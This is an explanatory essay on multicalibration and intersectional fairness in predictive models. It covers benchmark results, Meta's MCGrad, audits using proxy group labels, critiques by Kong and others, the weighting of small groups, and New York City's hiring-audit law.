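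Badly calibrated models improved much more. Naive Bayes, which treats every input as independent and tends to give extreme scores, had a worst-group error of 0.287 on the medical data. The original algorithm reduced it to 0.104, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.122 without using the groups. This older technique corrects everyone's scores with the same table and never reverses the order of two people's scores. It needs no tuning, whereas Hansen and colleagues had to search through many settings to make the multicalibration algorithms work well.

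The algorithms did better on text and images. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, most notably from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects cancer in images of lymph nodes.

The correction also needs its own data. A neural network often fits its training data so closely that it looks calibrated there, so developers have to hold back other cases to find its errors, which leaves fewer for training. On U.S. mortgage applications, getting the lowest worst-group error reduced accuracy by about 2%.

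These results support checking a model before correcting it, and trying isotonic regression as the first correction. They provide less evidence about the far larger group classes that the theory covers.

### Multicalibration at Meta

Having to list groups was an obstacle at Meta because many engineers did not know which ones to choose. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and finds the groups itself.

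MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds small trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The trees take a person's features and the model's score as inputs, so a branch can isolate a group such as people under 30 in Brazil with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and the tree adjusts their scores. The new scores may be miscalibrated in new places, so MCGrad feeds them into another round of trees. It stops when the loss on held-out validation data rises. If the first round raises that loss, MCGrad leaves the original model unchanged.

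Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets with 11,000 to 3.2 million records, starting from logistic regression. They first measured multicalibration error over a large set of groups generated by combining features. MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 datasets and reduced it by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. They then used Hansen and colleagues' short lists of groups, which were based on attributes such as race, gender and age. MCGrad had the lowest error on only 5 of the 11 datasets, but its average reduction was 54%, compared with 36% for the original algorithm, which had been given the listed groups.

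Their error measure reflects how strong the statistical evidence is that a group's scores are wrong. For the same miscalibration, a group 100 times larger counts about 10 times as much. A large reduction in this measure can therefore come mostly from large groups, so it is weak evidence of improvement in small ones.

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad in production on 147 models that were serving Meta's users. On one platform, they compared it with Platt scaling, which adjusts every score using one S-shaped curve fitted to past outcomes. Like isotonic regression, Platt scaling ignores groups. In live comparisons, MCGrad was significantly better for 24 of 27 models, and Meta switched those models to it. On a second platform, they measured log loss, which penalises a model most when it is confident and wrong. Adding MCGrad lowered log loss for 88.7% of 120 models, though the median improvement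 was only 1.4%. In a later round with 65 models, it lowered log loss for 80.3%.

Tax and colleagues conclude that multicalibration need not reduce predictive performance and that isotonic regression is no real substitute for it, contradicting Hansen and colleagues on both points. The disagreement is probably due partly to their different error measures and starting models. Logistic regression misses many patterns that trees can find, so adding trees should help whether or not the goal is multicalibration. But this cannot explain the 24 successes in production, because those models were already boosted trees.

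Tax and colleagues report predictive performance and calibration in production only over all cases, with no figures for protected groups. A model can improve on both measures while getting worse for a small minority. The deployment therefore does not show that Meta's models discriminate less, although it does show that multicalibration can run at the scale of a million predictions per second and usually improves predictions. The evidence for protected groups comes from the public datasets.

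### When nobody has recorded race or sex

Checking whether a model is fair to protected groups requires knowing who belongs to them, and hospitals and lenders often lack that information or aren't allowed to use it. One solution is to use a second model, called a proxy, to guess group membership from other data. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) worked out what fairness guarantees are possible with proxies. They assume that a separate dataset with the true attributes is available for building the proxy and measuring how often it is wrong.

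If e is the share of people whom the proxy misclassifies and m is the main model's mean squared error, then

error in the true group ≤ error in the proxy group + min(e, √(m × e)).

This holds for both multiaccuracy and multicalibration. If a proxy for Black women is wrong about 2.7% of people and the main model's mean squared error is 0.16, the extra term is 0.027. A developer can calculate the whole right-hand side without knowing anyone's race or sex.

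The developer can also lower the guaranteed maximum error across all groups by correcting the model on the proxy groups. Bharti and colleagues hid the race of Californian workers and predicted whether they earned more than $50,000. Correction lowered the maximum from 0.21 to 0.13. When they hid sex and predicted public health insurance coverage, it fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The sex proxy worked well partly because the data recorded whether a person had given birth in the past year. On 127,118 chest X-rays, with both race and sex hidden, correction lowered the maximum for a decision tree from 0.42 to 0.13. It barely lowered the maximum for two better-calibrated models, which started at 0.11 and 0.12. This fits Hansen and colleagues' findings.

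The guarantee is weak for small groups because the errors in the formula are weighted by the group's share of the population. Suppose Black women make up 5% of the people in the example above. Even if the scores look perfect in the proxy group, an allowance of 0.027 permits an average error of 0.027/0.05, or 54 percentage points, among Black women. Correcting the main model cannot remove the proxy's mistakes, so only a better proxy would help much.

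A more accurate proxy also reveals more about what people have not disclosed. Bharti and colleagues warn that proxies can compromise privacy or reinforce discrimination, and recommend using them only to assess and promote fairness.

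## Whether subgroup measures capture intersectional discrimination

Crenshaw described discrimination in which the harm to Black women can exceed the sum of racism and sexism. Scholars disagree about whether a company with complete data on race and sex could show that its model is free of such discrimination by finding no gap between any subgroups defined by the two.

An auditor can test part of her thesis with numbers. In Buolamwini and Gebru's audit, if the effects of sex (1.7 percentage points) and skin type (6.0 points) on Microsoft's error rate added up, the rate for darker-skinned women would be 7.7%, but it was 20.8%. For Face++, the same calculation gives 5.9%, against an actual rate of 34.5%. Subgroup fairness and multicalibration treat a gap the same whether or not it exceeds the sum of the single-attribute gaps, so the auditor has to do this calculation separately.

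### Attributes or oppression

In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Kong (2022) argues that computer scientists have mostly taken intersectional fairness to mean equal rates across combinations of attributes. In her view, Black women suffer oppression because racism and sexism together shape what it means to be Black and a woman, and dividing a dataset into smaller groups doesn't examine racism or sexism.

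Kong's main example is the face classifiers, whose training images probably included few Black women. She suggests that the workers who collected the images may have treated white or male faces as typical human ones. Few Black women work as developers at the large technology companies, so a team may not notice who is missing. The image workers are also badly paid and risk losing access to the platform if they ignore their instructions. None of this requires anyone to intend harm. A company could equalise its error rates without changing any of these conditions, a fix Kong calls a "band-aid solution".

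*Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness against six themes from the literature on intersectionality. Almost all of the papers (97%) touched on complexity, which computer scientists often take to mean a large number of groups, and 83% touched on social justice, but only 53% touched on power. One paper handled intersectionality by combining two columns of its dataset into a variable called EthnicMarital. The percentages are rough because the sample came from a single Google Scholar search. But a paper counted as touching on a theme if it answered just one question about it, even implicitly, so the low figure for power is unlikely to be the result of a strict test.

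Turcios and colleagues found gaps in how three machine-learning projects applied intersectionality, including one that based its design workshops on feminist theory. The researchers ask developers not to dilute social identities for computational convenience or fit people rigidly into equations. These guidelines are hard to satisfy because any comparison of rates has to put people into categories. Read strictly, they would rule out auditing altogether.

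Defenders of subgroup measures can answer that an audit can reveal a harm without explaining or remedying it. Buolamwini and Gebru did not need a theory of racism and sexism to show how badly the classifiers did on darker-skinned women, and Kong's explanation starts from their figures. The critics accept this much. Kong describes equal rates across subgroups as "a step forward", and Ovalle and colleagues write that they "do not reject subgroup fairness outright".

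They make a stronger case against the conclusion that a model with equal rates is therefore fair. Police could use a face recognition system mainly in Black neighborhoods, and even if it were equally accurate for every group, its error rates would not reveal where it was used. Other harms don't involve a decision about a person. For example, Kong cites the scholar Safiya Noble, whose Google search for "black girls" returned mostly pornographic websites.

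### Who chooses the groups

Kong also poses a dilemma about how finely to divide people into groups. She imagines a hiring model, trained on a company's past employees, that favors white men over Asian women. The company could equalize hiring rates across race and sex. But the model might also rate Asian men with U.S. citizenship and a West Coast degree below Asian men with work visas and an East Coast degree. If the company protects those groups too, it has no obvious reason to stop before every group contains one person. Kong argues that if it stops earlier, its choice of groups is arbitrary, which is the fault it set out to correct.

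Kearns et al. and Hébert-Johnson et al. consider only groups that simple rules can identify. This resolves much of the first half of the dilemma, because an auditor can find a badly treated group without listing every group.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give a principled reason for stopping there. Suppose that, after the outcomes are known, someone points to a set of people who did better than their scores predicted. If a simple rule could have picked them out beforehand, the algorithm overlooked their potential and is at fault. If no efficient method could have done so, they were lucky, and nobody could reasonably have expected better scores.

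Kong, however, sees the contents of the data as a political matter. She describes how airport body scanners treat Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar. The security officer has to select "male" or "female", and the scanner compares the passenger's body with a standard for that sex. Costanza-Chock's body differs from both standards, so either choice sets off an alarm. An auditor who compares false alarm rates by race and sex will miss the problem, because the system has no category for nonbinary people.

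This objection is weaker against multicalibration than against methods limited to a list of protected attributes, because multicalibration can define groups using any recorded feature. An auditor with the scans and a record of false alarms might find that the alarms cluster around certain body shapes, much as Kim and colleagues' auditor identified darker-skinned women without using skin-type labels. Someone would still have to recognise whom the pattern affects and conclude that the two-way choice caused it.

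Someone, usually the developer whose model is being examined, also has to choose the features and decide how complicated the rules may be. Even MCGrad, which finds groups automatically, starts from features that an engineer supplies. Using only legally protected attributes would leave the choice to legislators and courts, but Kong points out that legal protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is relatively new.

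Still, a choice that people can contest is not necessarily arbitrary. Kong's emphasis on oppression gives a reason to protect Asian women before West Coast graduates. Discrimination is a likely explanation for a company's failure to promote Asian women, while the poor record of a few West Coast graduates may be a coincidence. If developers publish their features and rules with reasons like this, outsiders can dispute specific choices.

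### How much protection small groups get

Subgroup fairness weights a group's gap by its share of the population, so it protects smaller groups less. With a tolerance γ of 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of the population and has an acceptance rate 50 percentage points below average scores 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and passes. A group that makes up 20% and has a gap of 6 points scores 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012 and fails. At this tolerance, a group below 1% has no protection, because no gap can exceed 100 points.

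The weighting accounts for the larger sampling error in small groups. In a sample of 10,000 people, an acceptance rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 2 points for a group of 2,000, 10 points for a group of 100 and 31 points for a group of 10. Multiplying each gap by the group's share of the sample shrinks the least certain gaps the most. The margin of error on the product is at most about 0.01 for any one group, so an auditor can apply the same threshold to groups of every size.

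But the weighting discounts small groups more than their statistical uncertainty justifies. In this sample the 1% group contains 100 people, and a gap of 50 points is five times the margin of error. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large, even across thousands of comparisons, yet the model passes.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) proposes three requirements for a measure of intersectional fairness. "Minimal justice" forbids a lower standard for disadvantaged groups. "Consistent conceptualization" requires the measure to express one idea of fairness without exceptions. "Incentive compatibility" means that developers must not get a better result by collecting less data or by knowingly making wrong predictions.

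One objection to weighting by group size is that it violates minimal justice, because disadvantaged groups are often small and datasets tend to underrepresent them further. It can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. Multiplying the accuracy gap by the group's share of the data gives 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data until the group makes up 20%, and the accuracy figures stay the same, the product rises to 0.14, and a model that passed can now fail. In tests on four datasets, adding members of a small group usually raised the product, while adding data on everyone in the same proportions did not.

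An auditor can easily fix the incentive problem by taking each group's share from population figures instead of the sample, so that collecting more data does not change the group's weight. The objection from justice is harder to answer, because the formula is designed to give small groups less weight.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking whether a model is accurate enough for every group, instead of equally accurate. For a group of n people and an accuracy of m, they calculate the range

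m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

An "optimist" presumes the model is fair and uses the upper limit, while a "pessimist" presumes it is unfair and uses the lower one. If accuracy is 70%, the range is about 62% to 78% for a group of 100 and 46% to 94% for a group of 10. When 80% is required, the optimist clears the model for the group of 10 but not for the group of 100. The pessimist is stricter, but a tiny group can determine the result. In one dataset, the pessimist's score for the whole model was −0.11, which is impossible for an accuracy, because one group contained a single Hawaiian girl.

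Himmelreich and colleagues offer both measures as illustrations, and neither properly handles overlapping groups. Both also permit large inequalities. For example, given enough data, a model that is 99% accurate for white men and 82% accurate for Black women meets an 80% standard.

A newer measure, maximum subgroup discrepancy, looks for the group whose share of the accepted people differs most from its share of the rejected people. It does not escape the weighting. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, proved that for every group

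difference in shares = size-weighted gap / (acceptance rate × rejection rate).

The overall acceptance and rejection rates don't depend on which group the auditor examines, so the same group ranks as worst treated under both measures. Suppose the model accepts half of all people. The 1% group with a 50-point gap makes up 2% of the rejected and none of the accepted, a difference of 0.02. The 20% group with a 6-point gap makes up 22.4% of the rejected and 17.6% of the accepted, a difference of 0.048, so it still ranks as worse treated.

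This work makes the search for the worst group in the data more reliable. Given enough time, an exact optimisation program finds that group, whereas ordinary learning software may miss it. However, the running time can grow exponentially. Němeček and colleagues concede that neglecting small groups is a shortcoming, but they see merit in auditing every group that has enough data.

### New York City's hiring rule

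Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received notice, according to the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that auditors must cover sex, race and ethnicity separately, as well as combined groups such as Black women. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 20% of Black women and 40% of white men, the group with the highest rate, the ratio for Black women is 0.5 regardless of how many of them applied.

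Auditors may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, though Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* notes that the published summary must still give the number of applicants. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes the exclusion as consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection. Black women, whose claim the Missouri court refused to hear, made up less than 2% of employees at the General Motors plant in 1973. An auditor could have excluded them if they had made up the same share of a hiring tool's applicants.

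A percentage is also a poor guide to statistical reliability. If a tool has screened a million applicants, a category of 1.9% contains 19,000 people, enough to measure its selection rate to within one percentage point. If the tool has screened 500, a category of 3% contains only 15 people, yet the auditor has to include it. A minimum number of people would be a better threshold for reliability.

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the country. In November 2026, WilmerHale told its clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

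### Equal error rates or accurate scores

Even when everyone agrees on the groups, calibrated scores can produce unequal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who predicts, a year ahead, the chance of rain on ten winter days in two cities. The forecast is 80% for every day in city A and 20% for every day in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The mayor of A still complains that the forecasts hurt tourism, because they gave her city's sunny days a much higher chance of rain than B's equally sunny days. If tourists treat any forecast above 50% as a prediction of rain, the false positive rate is 100% in A and 0% in B.

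The forecaster did nothing wrong, because nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones a year ahead. A forecast of 50% for both cities would remove the difference, but it would be too low for A and too high for B, and it would raise the mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.25.

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) recounts the same conflict over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants who did not. COMPAS's developer answered that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ.

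Unlike rain, the outcomes that a hiring model predicts can depend on how the employer treated people in the past. Kong's imaginary employer defines success as staying for four years and receiving at least one promotion. It hardly ever promoted Asian women, and many of them left. A multicalibrated model would accurately predict that Asian women rarely succeed there, and the employer could then use that prediction, which reflects its own discrimination, as a reason to reject more of them.

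Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that "unfair" data is the most important aspect of algorithmic fairness that multicalibration does not address. They write that even with unlimited data, preferential treatment may be appropriate, for example where past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries and so its ability to repay loans. Supporters of equal error rates can therefore defend departing from the recorded probabilities as deliberate "corrective discrimination".

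Such a correction would be harmful in other cases. Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. If a testing company lowered its risk estimates for Ashkenazi customers to equalise false positives, it would mislead them about a real danger. In such cases, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prefer accurate predictions within each group, even if more Ashkenazi customers receive a false warning.

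Equal error rates are also a weaker safeguard against biased records than they seem, because they are calculated from those records. At Kong's company, a false positive is an applicant whom the model recommends but who then "fails", perhaps only because the company refuses to promote her. Statistical parity avoids this problem by ignoring outcomes, but Kong thinks it can still be too weak. If 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy graduate program, equal admission rates might mean accepting 10 of the men and 1 of the women. By a 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy doctorate in the United States. Kong argues that equal rates would preserve this imbalance and that the program may need to accept two or all three of the women.

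European Union law does not treat unequal rates as proof of discrimination. As Grazioso and colleagues explain, a disparity can shift the burden of proof to the organisation responsible, which may then try to convince a court that its practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest studying whether developers could apply corrective measures to scores that are already multicalibrated. A lender might first estimate each applicant's chance of repayment as accurately as possible, then decide separately how far to compensate for past discrimination. That could work for loans because the lender can observe repayment, but it would be much harder at Kong's company, whose records do not show which Asian women deserved promotion.
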